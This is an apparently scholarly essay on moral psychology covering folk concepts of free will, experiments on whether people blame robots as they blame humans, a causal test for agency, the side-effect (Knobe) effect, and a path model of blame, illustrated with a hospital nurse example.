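Many people would object that a robot can't be a moral agent because it has no free will. How good this objection is depends partly on what they mean by free will. In-Mind's *Free will without metaphysics* recommends looking at the folk concept rather than the long-standing philosophical question of whether a free choice must be independent of prior causes. When Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle asked people what having free will meant, they mostly talked about making choices, doing what one wants and being free of constraints. Weisman and colleagues found a hint of the same view. Their participants grouped "having free will" with hunger and pain more than with moral self-control, perhaps because they understood it as the ability to start an action without outside causes or constraints.

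On this understanding, a nurse acts freely if she could have checked the label and nobody stopped her, even if physics had fixed her decision in advance. A locked cabinet or a threat from a doctor would count against her acting freely.

A later experiment by the same two psychologists (Brown University, 2014) included a robot character with neither a soul nor the ability to choose. Participants attributed neither free will nor blame to it. Because the robot lacked both traits, this result alone can't show which one matters, but Malle concluded that people rarely apply the idea of a soul in day-to-day situations. The results also suggest that people could come to see a sophisticated robot as having free will if they believed it capable of independent, intentional choice. Malle and Scheutz rely on the same modest notion of free will when they argue that people could blame robots, since a robot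 might choose between options without anyone forcing it.

A sceptic could reply that the robot's program is itself a constraint. Ordinary people might agree if the robot follows a single fixed rule, but not if it weighs several options, much as they don't usually treat a person's upbringing as a constraint.

### Judging robots, companies and people

Most people seem willing to judge robots morally, at least in stories. Malle and Scheutz report in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* that about 30 percent of participants in earlier studies dismissed the idea of an artificial moral agent outright. Most of the others judged humans and machines by the same criteria, including the capacity to choose.

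Participants did not always judge humans and robots alike. In the story, a runaway train is about to kill four miners, and a repairman or a repair robot can divert it so that it kills one. Participants blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot more for doing nothing. When Malle and Scheutz added pictures, this difference appeared only when the robot looked mechanical. Participants judged a humanoid robot more as they judged the human, even though the text described both robots in the same words.

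Stuart and Kneer compared a human, a company and a robot. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". Half of the stories stated that Jarvis knew about the pollution, and half that Jarvis did not. In half, a dry season followed and many people fell ill. In the rest, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

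Participants thought the action equally wrong whoever did it. Blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew. Setting the other factors aside, knowledge explained about 22 percent of the variation in blame and the type of agent about 4 percent. Participants blamed the company almost exactly as much as the employee, and in most versions they blamed the robot somewhat less.

Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people mean it literally when they ascribe knowledge to robots. Participants rated four statements: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. They did not prefer the cautious wordings for the robot, as they should have if they ascribed knowledge to robots only as a figure of speech. Stuart and Kneer take this as evidence that people ascribe knowledge to robots in the full sense.

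That conclusion is too strong for the design. Participants had already read that Jarvis knew, so those who agreed were partly repeating the story. They could also agree with all four statements without choosing among them. The question about desire is more informative because the story never mentioned what Jarvis wanted. On average, participants leaned against saying that the human, the company or the robot wanted to pollute the water, and to about the same degree for all three.

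Oddly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, though the difference was barely significant when the robot knew of the risk and not significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people want to find a human to hold responsible. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart ran a related experiment with 347 participants and found that the outcome had no reliable effect on blame for the robot.

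That second experiment varied how much the robot could understand. The simplest Jarvis had concepts such as potato and dollar but not pollution or human health. A more advanced version had those concepts too, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced version also had something like emotions. All three were aware of a 20 percent chance of polluting the water. Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and adding emotions made no difference to blame.

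Kneer and Stuart infer that a robot needs a theory of mind before people will blame it. But their middle robot gained both a theory of mind and the concept of human health, so either could have raised the blame. They also warn that blame may move from owners to their machines. When the robot, Jarvis, was more capable, participants judged the company that used it less reckless and the company's decision less wrong, but the drop in blame for the company just missed statistical significance.

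Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, looked at what goes into the judgement. They told 625 British participants about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines, described as having high or low agency and high or low experience. Participants read nine scenarios, in one of which Alice swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian, and rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was. Zhang and colleagues then fitted equations that predict wrongness W from harm H and intention I, where each runs from 0 to 1:

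Humans: W = 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI + 0.161

Machines: W = 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI + 0.199

Harm counts for more in the judgement of machines, and intention counts for more in the judgement of humans. Zhang and colleagues also give simplified equations for machines with high and low agency. Putting extreme cases into them gives these predictions:

| | Human | High-agency machine | Low-agency machine |
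|---|---|---|---|
| Severe accident (H = 1, I = 0) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Severe deliberate harm (H = 1, I = 1) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Intended act, no harm (H = 0, I = 1) | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

People judge a low-agency machine more harshly than a human after an accident, and more leniently after deliberate harm. They judge a high-agency machine nearly the same as a human in both cases. Descriptions of the machine's feelings had no consistent effect on these judgments, which fits Kneer and Stuart's result about emotions.

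The finding about accidents is fairly solid, since it appears in both of the statistical models that Zhang and colleagues ran. Their claim that intention matters more for high-agency machines is weaker. The simplified equations leave out a term that was significant in only one of the models. If it were included, perceived agency would raise the weight of intention only when harm is very high. Harm and intention also explain about half of the variation in judgements of humans but only about a quarter for machines, so something else must affect how people judge machines. These judgements may not be stable, and Malle and Scheutz expect responses to robots to change as science, industry and the media change what people know about them.

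### A causal test for agency

All of this evidence concerns what people see as an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that does not depend on an observer's impressions. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In their examples, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would not adapt if someone widened the pipe.

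In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. An experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and the mouse starts heading left. She could instead leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that p = 0.25. The mouse should then also head left, since it will usually slip to the right.

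Kenton and colleagues make this precise with a structural causal model, a set of variables and equations for working out what would happen if a variable were set differently. They pair each variable with another that represents the rule governing it. The mouse's choice has a decision rule, its position has a rule set by the ice, and its reward has a rule set by the cheese's location. The experimenter changes one rule at a time and checks whether any other rule changes. The decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, which marks the choice as a decision.

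She can also identify the mouse's goal. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop responding to the ice. Its response to the cheese does not depend on any further effect in this way, so the cheese is its goal.

The infants in Gergely and Csibra's study were watching for the same kind of adaptation when the barrier disappeared. The triangles in Heider and Simmel's film fail the test because they would follow the same path across the screen whatever happened around them, although the filmmakers could have drawn a different path.

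Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Excluding the thermostat itself agrees with the everyday view that it has no aims of its own. But the boundary is awkward, because by the same reasoning a plant together with the natural selection that shaped it would seem to be an agent, and few people would say that.

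The test differs most from everyday judgement when it is applied to machines that have finished learning. A program trained by trial and error to win at chess will usually keep playing for checkmate even if the rules change so that checkmate loses. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the finished program. A person playing against the program would still do well to assume that it wants to win. A program that could take in information about the rule change and play differently would pass the test.

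We learn little about someone's responsibility or values from the fact that they pass the test. The mouse passes, but nobody blames mice for what they do. The nurse who steals opioids also passes, because she would go to the new cabinet if the ward moved the tablets and she found out. The test correctly identifies her as an agent pursuing the tablets, but it can't show that she wishes she weren't pursuing them.

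## Acting intentionally

Agents do many things by accident. The nurse who misreads a label gives the wrong dose, but she doesn't give it intentionally.

People use "intention" and "intentionally" for different things. An intention is a state of mind that a person may never carry out, while "intentionally" describes how someone performed an act.

### The five conditions

*Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) describes studies that Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe published in 1997 on what ordinary people mean by acting intentionally. Participants in the first study rated how intentional 20 briefly described behaviours were, on a scale from 0 to 7. About half of them were given a definition first, but this did not affect how well they agreed. On average, each participant's ratings correlated at 0.80 with those of the rest of the group. Malle and Knobe concluded that people already share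 a concept of intentional action and don't need a definition. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar) reports two replications, with 46 and 817 participants, that support this conclusion. People who share the concept can still disagree about particular cases. When participants had to answer yes or no, they were divided on 7 of the 20 behaviours.

Malle and Knobe then asked 159 students what it means to do something intentionally. Of the definitions, 51 percent mentioned an intention or decision, 39 percent a belief about the act or its consequences, 27 percent a desire, and 23 percent awareness of what one is doing, but none mentioned all four.

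Nobody mentioned skill either, although some philosophers thought it was necessary. Malle and Knobe tested this with a story about a novice at darts who hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try and misses badly on his second. Most participants (77 percent) agreed that he wanted to hit it each time, but only 16 percent said he hit it intentionally. When the story had him hit it twice in a row, 55 percent said the first hit was intentional. The students had probably left skill out of their definitions because they were thinking of social behaviour, where people take skill for granted.

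Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, lists the resulting five conditions. To do something intentionally, a person must have:

- a desire for an outcome,
- a belief that the act will lead to that outcome,
- an intention to perform the act, which results from the desire and the belief,
- the skill to perform it, and
- awareness of performing it.

In the main test of the conditions, 132 students read about David, who flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to a movie. It lands on tails, which means they go. The experimenters varied whether David wanted to see the movie, whether he had heard what tails stood for, and whether he had learned to control the coin. They did not vary intention or awareness, so the last two rows below extend the story and have no figures.

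| Missing condition | David's situation | Participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | He wants to go, knows what tails means and can almost always get it | 76% say he got tails intentionally |
| Desire | He knows what tails means but doesn't want to go | 31% say he tried for tails |
| Belief | He wants to go but didn't hear what tails means | 21% say he tried for tails |
| Skill | He wants to go and knows what tails means, but does no better than chance | 3% say he got tails intentionally |
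| Intention | He could get tails but has decided to leave it to luck | – |
| Awareness | He plans to get tails, but his practised hand flips the coin while he is absorbed in telling a story | – |

When David had both the desire and the belief, 81 percent said he tried for tails. When he lacked skill, however, almost nobody said he got tails intentionally. Participants therefore distinguished what he intended from what he did intentionally. Removing only the desire or only the belief is harder than it looks from the list, because David would then have no reason to form the intention.

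How someone explains an act also affects whether others think it was intentional. In another study, Malle gave participants the sentence "Anne drove above the speed limit" with either a reason for driving fast or a mere cause of it. Participants considered the speeding intentional if they read a reason and unintentional if they read a cause. A care robot that explains a nurse's error should therefore choose its words carefully. "She wanted to finish the round early" gives a reason and implies that she acted intentionally, while "she was tired" gives only a cause.

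### Intentions, desires and predictions

In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are parts of plans. Suppose a nurse wants to hear her daughter sing on Friday evening and also wants the overtime pay for working then. She can rationally have both desires, but she can't rationally intend both to attend and to work, because she knows she can't be in two places at once.

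If she decides on the concert, she treats the question as settled and reopens it only if something important comes up. She starts to work out the means, such as who could cover her shift, and turns down other plans that would clash with the concert. A desire doesn't have these effects until she commits to acting on it. Someone who knows that she intends to go, and not only that she would like to, can therefore predict that she will look for cover.

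Bratman's account also separates intending something from predicting it. The nurse may be certain that traffic will make her late for the concert, but she doesn't intend to be late. She won't work out how to be late, and if the road is clear she won't slow down. English partly hides the difference, since "I'm going to be late" and "I'm going to leave at five" have the same form. Malle and Nelson give the example of a dentist who knows that a treatment will hurt. They think most people would be uncomfortable saying that she intends the pain, although some judges and legal codes have treated foreseeing a result as intending it.

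Bratman distinguishes desire from intention. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) propose that ordinary people also do so, by looking for three signs of an intention: it concerns the person's own action, it results from reasoning, and it involves commitment. In a sample from newspapers and magazines, the objects of the verbs "intend", "plan" and "decide" concerned the agent herself 98 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for "want", "wish" and "hope".

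Malle and Knobe also asked students to fill in missing verbs. For "I am serious: I _____ you to be back by midnight!", 94 percent chose a verb of desire. When the word "you" was removed, 82 percent chose a verb of intention. This may partly reflect English grammar, because "I intend you to be back" sounds odd whatever the speaker has in mind. The results about reasoning avoid this problem because students completed the same words, "_____ to make a large charity donation", in two contexts. After a sentence that gave Carl's reason for donating, 97 percent chose a verb of intention. When Carl still knew little about charities, only 43 percent did.

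Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, likewise puts the plan at the centre of the folk theory of intentional action, describing it as a mental representation that connects an action to a goal. Desires set the goal, beliefs indicate which actions would achieve it, and foreseen undesirable side effects count against the plan.

### Ends, means and side effects

An end is what someone is ultimately trying to achieve, and a means is something she brings about to achieve it. A side effect is an outcome she foresees but pursues neither as an end nor as a means. When a dentist drills a patient's tooth, her end is a healthy tooth, her means is drilling, and the patient's pain is a side effect.

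Philosophers often illustrate the difference with pairs of trolley cases. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can send it onto a side track that loops back to the main track just before the five. In the first case, a heavy man is standing on the loop, and his body will stop the trolley. In the second, a boulder on the loop will stop the trolley, but a man is standing in front of it. In both cases, the bystander's end is to save the five, and one man dies.

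The bystander uses the man as a means only in the first case, because if he jumped clear, the trolley would go round the loop and kill the five. If the man in front of the boulder jumped clear, the bystander would save everyone. On Bratman's account, a person who intends something takes steps to bring it about. A bystander who planned to stop the trolley with the heavy man would therefore have a reason to keep him on the track, whereas in the boulder case she would have good reason to warn the man.

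According to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, this difference can determine whether an act is permissible. In its usual form, the doctrine allows an act with a good and a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not a means to the good one, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one. So it permits the bystander to send the trolley towards the boulder but not towards the heavy man. These conditions are explicit enough that researchers have programmed versions of them.

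Many people seem to roughly follow the doctrine. In an online study that Marc Hauser and colleagues published in 2007, 72 percent of participants thought it permissible to turn the trolley when a heavy object would stop it, compared with 56 percent when the man's body would. The difference is modest, and a majority accepted each.

The doctrine is also unclear about what counts as the means. The bystander could claim that she needed only the man's body to be in the way, and that his death was a side effect she would have been happy to avoid. Most people would find this a poor excuse. Defenders of the doctrine often answer that some effects are too closely connected for a person to intend one without the other, but they have not agreed on how close the connection must be.

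### When the plan succeeds by accident

People sometimes get exactly what they intended without bringing it about intentionally. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man he is holding on a rope. He knows he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the desire causes the desired result in the wrong way. *Causal deviance and the ascription of intent and blame* (Rogers, Alicke and colleagues, 2019) uses the term more broadly for cases in which events depart from what the agent anticipated or from what normally happens. One of its examples is a gunman who misses his target and kills a bystander.

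Malle and Knobe's conditions rule out Davidson's climber because he never formed an intention. But suppose he had decided to let go in a minute's time, and that decision unnerved him so much that his grip loosened. He then has the desire, the belief, the intention and the skill to open his hand, and he may be aware that his grip is slipping, but he still doesn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers say that the intention has to cause the act "in the right way", but they have found it hard to say what the right way is. Part of the answer is probably that the plan has to guide the movement. The frightened climber's plan doesn't guide his hand, since he would not have shaken the rope free if it had snagged on his glove.

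Malle and Nelson describe an experiment with an accident of this sort. They told 72 students about Joan Edmonds, who dislikes a new colleague, Jonathan Baite. She hears that he hates getting phone calls at home and decides to wake him with one at six in the morning. In one version, she rings her mother first, gets no answer and then calls Baite. In the other, she dials her mother's number, but a switchboard error connects her to Baite. On a scale from 0 to 7, the students blamed her much more for the deliberate call (5.7) than for the accidental one (1.5). They blamed her about equally for intending to call him (5.3 and 4.9).

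So a machine that recorded only that Edmonds wanted to disturb Baite and did disturb him would misjudge the accidental call. It also has to record her plan and check whether she made the call by following it. The law does not always require the outcome to come about as planned. Under the rule of transferred intent, someone who tries to kill one person and kills another by mistake counts as having intended the death that occurred. Malle and Nelson would rather charge the killer with the attempted murder of the first person and, separately, the accidental killing of the second.

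### The chairman experiment

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can bring about side effects intentionally. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) notes that Alfred Mele had said they never do, while Bratman had said they sometimes do. Earlier work by Malle and Knobe had suggested that ordinary people agreed with Mele and called an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to produce it. Knobe came to think this conclusion was too hasty, so he tested it by giving each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories.

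In the first story, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board about a new program that will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, which harms the environment as expected.

In the second story, the vice-president tells the chairman that the program will increase profits and also help the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about helping the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it helps the environment as expected.

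In both stories the chairman wants the same thing, foresees the side effect and is indifferent to it. But 82 percent of readers of the first story said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of readers of the second said he helped it intentionally.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill and says he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77 percent of participants said he put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of the line of fire, only 30 percent said he did that intentionally. Across the two experiments, participants' ratings averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional.

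People are more willing to call a foreseen side effect intentional if they think it is bad than if they think it is good. Psychologists call this the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

The effect has held up well in large replications. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tried to reproduce 28 findings, including this one, across many samples and settings. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the effect size in that project as d = 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original. (The statistic d measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large.) FORRT also lists a successful replication in the project described in *Estimating the reproducibility of experimental philosophy* (Cova, Strickland and colleagues, 2021), where about 70 percent of 40 studies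 replicated.

In his later review, Knobe reports that researchers have also found the effect in Hindi speakers and, with a simpler story, in four-year-olds. At least one study did not find it. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh gave 416 Iranian students one of 16 scenarios each, half with harmful and half with helpful side effects. Only 26 students read each scenario, but an effect as large as the one in *Many Labs 2* should show up even in groups that small. The effect may therefore depend more on the story or the population than the successful replications suggest.

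### Why bad side effects seem intentional

Feltz's *The Knobe Effect* sorts explanations of the effect into two groups. Some attribute it to the concept of intentional action itself, while others explain it without changing the concept.

As with valuing, Knobe thinks that moral judgement is part of people's competence with the concept. He describes studies in which people also tended to agree that the chairman decided to harm the environment and to disagree that he decided to help it. In 2009 Dean Pettit and Knobe suggested that people compare the chairman's attitude with the attitude they would expect of him. He ought to be against harming the environment, so his indifference is more favourable to the harm than his attitude should be. He ought to be for helping it, so the same indifference is less favourable to the help than his attitude should be. Similarly, a drink at room temperature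 is cold for a coffee but warm for a beer.

However, participants did not, on average, agree that the chairman "intended" to harm the environment or that he "intended" to help it. Knobe and Burra, in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, conclude that people ascribe intentions based on the agent's psychology, but that their use of "intentionally" also depends on whether the behaviour is good or bad. These responses conflict with Malle and Knobe's five conditions, which make an intention necessary for acting intentionally. This is a reason either to revise the conditions or to doubt that people mean quite what they seem to mean when they say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

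Some psychologists think that the desire to blame distorts people's answers. Rogers and colleagues tested this with a story about Melissa, who hears someone in her house and fires a gun at a window to scare him away. The bullet ricochets and misses the man, a neighbour, by less than an inch. The 93 participants read that either Melissa or the neighbour was quarrelsome and disliked by almost everyone. When it was Melissa, they blamed her more on 11-point scales (6.81 against 5.00), thought the danger more foreseeable (6.98 against 5.60) and rated her as intending the injury more (4.69 against 3.20). They also thought she had come closer to killing him, although the bullet missed by the same distance in both versions.

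The judgements of distance do look like bias. The ratings of intent are less clear evidence of it, since a person who constantly quarrels with her neighbours may be more likely to want to hurt one. Even the higher rating was below the middle of the scale, so on average participants leaned against saying that Melissa meant to injure him. Rogers and colleagues also report a statistical analysis consistent with participants judging blame first, then foresight, then intent. But they measured these judgements without manipulating them, so the analysis can't establish the order.

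Blame also doesn't always lead people to judge an act intentional. Malle and Nelson discuss an English case from the 1970s in which a Mrs Hyam poured petrol through the letter box of a house and set fire to it, killing two girls. She said that she had only wanted to frighten their mother. When 20 groups of students discussed a version of the case, 16 concluded that she did not kill the girls intentionally. The side-effect effect doesn't seem to depend on strong emotion either. In 2006 Liane Young and colleagues found it in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in emotional responses.

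Other researchers think morality is not essential to the effect. Machery (2008) proposed that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in exchange for profit, and that they regard incurring such costs as intentional. In his example, Joe orders the largest smoothie in the shop. If the cashier says it comes in a commemorative cup, and Joe says he doesn't care about the cup, about 45 percent of respondents say he obtained the cup intentionally. If the cashier instead says the price has gone up by a dollar, and Joe says he doesn't care about that, about 95 percent say he paid the extra dollar intentionally. Nobody blames Joe for paying a dollar more, so blame can't explain this difference.

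However, the trade-off explanation seems incomplete. Ron Mallon replied with stories about terrorists who foresee additional deaths but don't regard them as a cost. Most people still said the terrorists caused those deaths intentionally, so the effect can occur even when the agent doesn't see the outcome as a cost.

In 2010 Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo argued that the effect tracks norms in general, because people learn more about someone's mind when she breaks a norm than when she follows one. If a nurse checks the chart, she may be conscientious or just following the ward's rules, but if she knows she should check it and doesn't, she has shown that something else mattered more to her. They found a similar asymmetry in experiments with norms that were not moral. On their account, people reason about minds much as a scientist would, using norms as part of the evidence.

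One of Knobe's own stories supports this explanation. An executive in Nazi Germany learns that a change to his business will, as a side effect, either break or comply with a law that helps the regime identify people by race. He says he doesn't care about the law. People are more likely to say that he broke the law intentionally than that he complied with it intentionally, although most readers think breaking it was better. If people called side effects intentional because they were bad, the pattern would be reversed. Knobe can reply that people judge very quickly whether an act breaks a norm, before considering whether the norm is good, but this brings his view close to Uttich and Lombrozo's.

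Perhaps people say "intentionally" because they have no better word to choose. If participants can answer only yes or no, denying that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally sounds like excusing him. In 2010 Steve Guglielmo and Malle let participants choose among several descriptions of what the chairman did. Most chose "knowingly", and few chose "intentionally". Guglielmo and Malle also found that judgements of intentionality varied with how much the chairman seemed to want the outcome, as the five conditions predict.

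*The Side-Effect Effect and “Intentionally”* (2026) raises a related doubt, based on a large collection of American English texts in which "intentionally" occurs 7,511 times. The word appears mostly in contexts of violence, deception, theft and other wrongdoing, and in positive contexts less than 10 percent of the time. It even accompanies verbs such as "murder" and "deceive", which already imply intent. So people may often use it to condemn an act or add emphasis. If that's right, they may find "intentionally helped" odd because they have seldom heard it.

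These figures may have another explanation, though. People deny responsibility for harm far more often than for help, so they have more occasion to say that a harm was intentional, even if the word has no negative meaning. The history of one English word also can't easily explain why "decided" produces the same pattern. Guglielmo and Malle's result is harder to dismiss, because it shows that many people who call the harm intentional would prefer a more exact description. But it doesn't explain why they seldom accept the same inexact word when the chairman helps.

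The norm explanation seems to cover the widest range of cases, including the Nazi law. It also fits Guglielmo and Malle's result, since people could use norms to judge what the chairman's choice reveals and still prefer to say that he acted "knowingly". Neither explanation supports the claim that people treat every blameworthy outcome as intended.

### Norms and the order of processing

The obvious design for a machine is a one-way pipeline, in which one module infers what someone believed, wanted and intended, and a second compares the result with the norms and reaches a verdict. Without information about norms, the first module would have to classify both chairmen as acting intentionally or neither, because each wants profit, foresees the side effect and doesn't care about it. Most people would judge one of them differently.

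How to repair the pipeline depends on which explanation is right. If moral judgement is part of the competence, the machine must evaluate the side effect before deciding whether to call the act intentional. If people use norms as evidence about minds, the first module needs access to the norms, but it can run before blame is assigned. If blame distorts people's answers, the machine needs to model the distortion only to predict what observers will say, as with a bias about values. A program that learns from human writing might pick up the asymmetry without any of these designs.

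The machine should also record what a person planned separately from whether people would say she acted intentionally. Suppose a hospital manager introduces a cheaper night schedule, knowing that it will disturb patients' sleep, and says she doesn't care about that. Many people would say that she disturbed the patients intentionally. But if a machine concluded that disturbing them was part of her plan, it would predict that she'd look for another way to disturb them if the new schedule turned out to be quiet. She would probably just be pleased with the savings.

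When the care robot reports on the schedule, it could avoid the disputed word "intentionally". Saying that she did not disturb them intentionally sounds like an excuse, and saying that she did may suggest malice. The robot could instead say, "She knew it would disturb them and went ahead anyway", which gives the staff the information they need, whichever explanation of the side-effect effect is correct.

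## Blaming and praising

To decide how much to blame a nurse for giving a wrong dose, her colleagues need to know more than whether she did it intentionally. She may have had a good reason for giving too much morphine on purpose, or been inexcusably careless in giving it by accident. Praise also depends on a person's mental states, though on different ones.

### Bad events, wrong acts and blame

People can judge that an event is bad, that an act is wrong, or that a person deserves blame. A morphine overdose is a bad event whether a nurse, a faulty pump or the patient himself caused it. Only an act can be wrong, such as giving the drug without checking the chart. Blame is directed at a person, and people can think an act is wrong without blaming whoever did it. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) mentions a participant in an earlier study who objected morally to sex between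 men but said she didn't blame the men, because it wasn't their fault. Another researcher found that fewer than 2 percent of ordinary people's definitions of blame referred to the behaviour being wrong.

People also have to justify blame more than the other two judgements. Someone can say that an act is just wrong and that she can't explain why. If she blames a nurse and says she can't explain why, her listeners will object, because blame can damage the nurse's reputation or get her fired. Malle and colleagues call the grounds a critic must be able to offer "warrant", for instance that the nurse had time to read the label. Communities don't always insist on warrant. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later paper on the same theory, lists conditions in which standards of evidence fall: the accused has low status or belongs to another group, the critic has high status or is anonymous,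 or the exchange takes place online.

Noticing that something bad has happened takes much less understanding of minds than blaming does. Malle and colleagues cite studies in which autistic people reliably recognized norm violations and told different kinds apart. Psychopaths can do this too, although they don't care about the norms.

### The path model

Malle and colleagues propose a path model, in which people arrive at blame by answering a series of questions, and each answer determines which question comes next.

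1. Did an event violate a norm?
2. Did an agent, either a person or a group, cause it? If not, people may feel angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, do the agent's reasons justify the act?
5. If not, should the agent have prevented the event (obligation), and could the agent have done so (capacity)?

Selfish or vengeful reasons increase blame, while reasons such as self-defence or a greater good reduce it. Obligations often come with a role, which is one reason people blame senior staff more than junior staff. Capacity is both mental and physical, since a person can prevent an event only if she can foresee it and has the means to stop it.

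The model gives these results for the nurse. The levels of blame follow from the model and are not experimental findings.

| What happened | Answers to the questions | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| A pump with an undetectable fault releases too much morphine | No agent caused the overdose | None |
| The nurse exceeds the prescribed dose because the patient is in agony and no doctor answers her calls | Intentional, with a reason that partly justifies it | Little |
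| She exceeds it so that a demanding patient will sleep through her shift | Intentional, with a selfish reason | Most |
| She misreads a label that she had time to check | Unintentional, but she should and could have prevented it | Moderate |
| She uses a vial that the factory had mislabelled | Unintentional, and she could not have prevented it | Little or none |
| She follows a chart with an arithmetical error, on a ward where only the pharmacist checks the arithmetic | Unintentional, and preventing it was not her job | Little or none |

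The third question is the most distinctive part of the model because it changes which facts are relevant. For example, whether the nurse had time to check the label matters a great deal if she misread it, but not at all if she wanted the patient to sleep through her shift.

People need not work through the questions slowly or consciously. An observer who hears that a man forgot his wife's birthday learns from "forgot" that he didn't do it intentionally and from "wife" that he had an obligation to remember. Observers may also have some answers already, for example if they think a colleague is reckless. Malle and colleagues expect people to follow the order of the questions only when they still have to find out the answers.

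### Testing whether the mind matters

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, compared how much desire, belief and outcome contribute to different moral judgements. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding with a partner in a sculpture class. Versions of the story differ in whether she wants to burn his hand, whether she believes her welding will burn it, and whether it does. Participants judged the wrongness of her act mainly by what she believed and wanted. When they judged how much blame and punishment she deserved, they also considered whether she caused harm.

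Cushman also tested a failed attempt, in which a runner tries to kill a rival by sprinkling poppy seeds on his food, falsely believing that the rival is allergic to them. People blamed the runner less if the rival happened to die from another ingredient than if he survived. Cushman suggested that two processes contribute to blame. In one, people start from the harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from the act and consider the mental state behind it. If the rival dies from another ingredient, the first process leads people away from blaming the runner. The path model has difficulty explaining this result, because the runner's attempt violates the same norm, with the same intention and for the same reason, in both versions.

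Malle and colleagues have their own objection to Cushman's account. He predicts that people will assign little blame when the agent had no bad intention, but he doesn't explain why they blame a nurse who could have read the label far more than one whose vial was mislabelled.

Brain stimulation provides another kind of evidence. The right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear, is more active when people think about what others believe. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues disrupted it with magnetic pulses in two experiments with about ten people each. Participants then judged failed attempts to harm, such as putting sugar in a friend's coffee in the belief that it is poison, more permissible than they did when the pulses went to a nearby control area. They probably gave less weight to what the person believed and more to the fact that nobody got hurt.

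Later studies have only partly agreed. In *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied a weak electric current to both sides of the head. According to a review, *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, one arrangement of the electrodes reduced blame for failed attempts, and the reverse arrangement increased blame for successful harms. However, Leloup, Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, point out that stimulation has mainly affected judgements of attempts in some studies and judgements of accidents in others. The area probably contributes to the use of beliefs in moral judgement, but perhaps in more than one way.

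Steve Guglielmo and Malle tested the order of the questions. They told participants about events that violated norms and let them ask any questions before deciding who or what was to blame. Participants who knew only that an event had happened mostly asked what caused it. If they knew that a person had caused it, they mostly asked whether it was intentional, and if they also knew it was intentional, they asked about the person's reasons. The pattern was less regular for unintentional events, where participants often asked whether the person could have prevented the event, but also asked about background details and other people who might be involved. In a second version, the experimenters offered pieces of information, and participants accepted the expected ones fastest and most often, even with only two seconds to respond.

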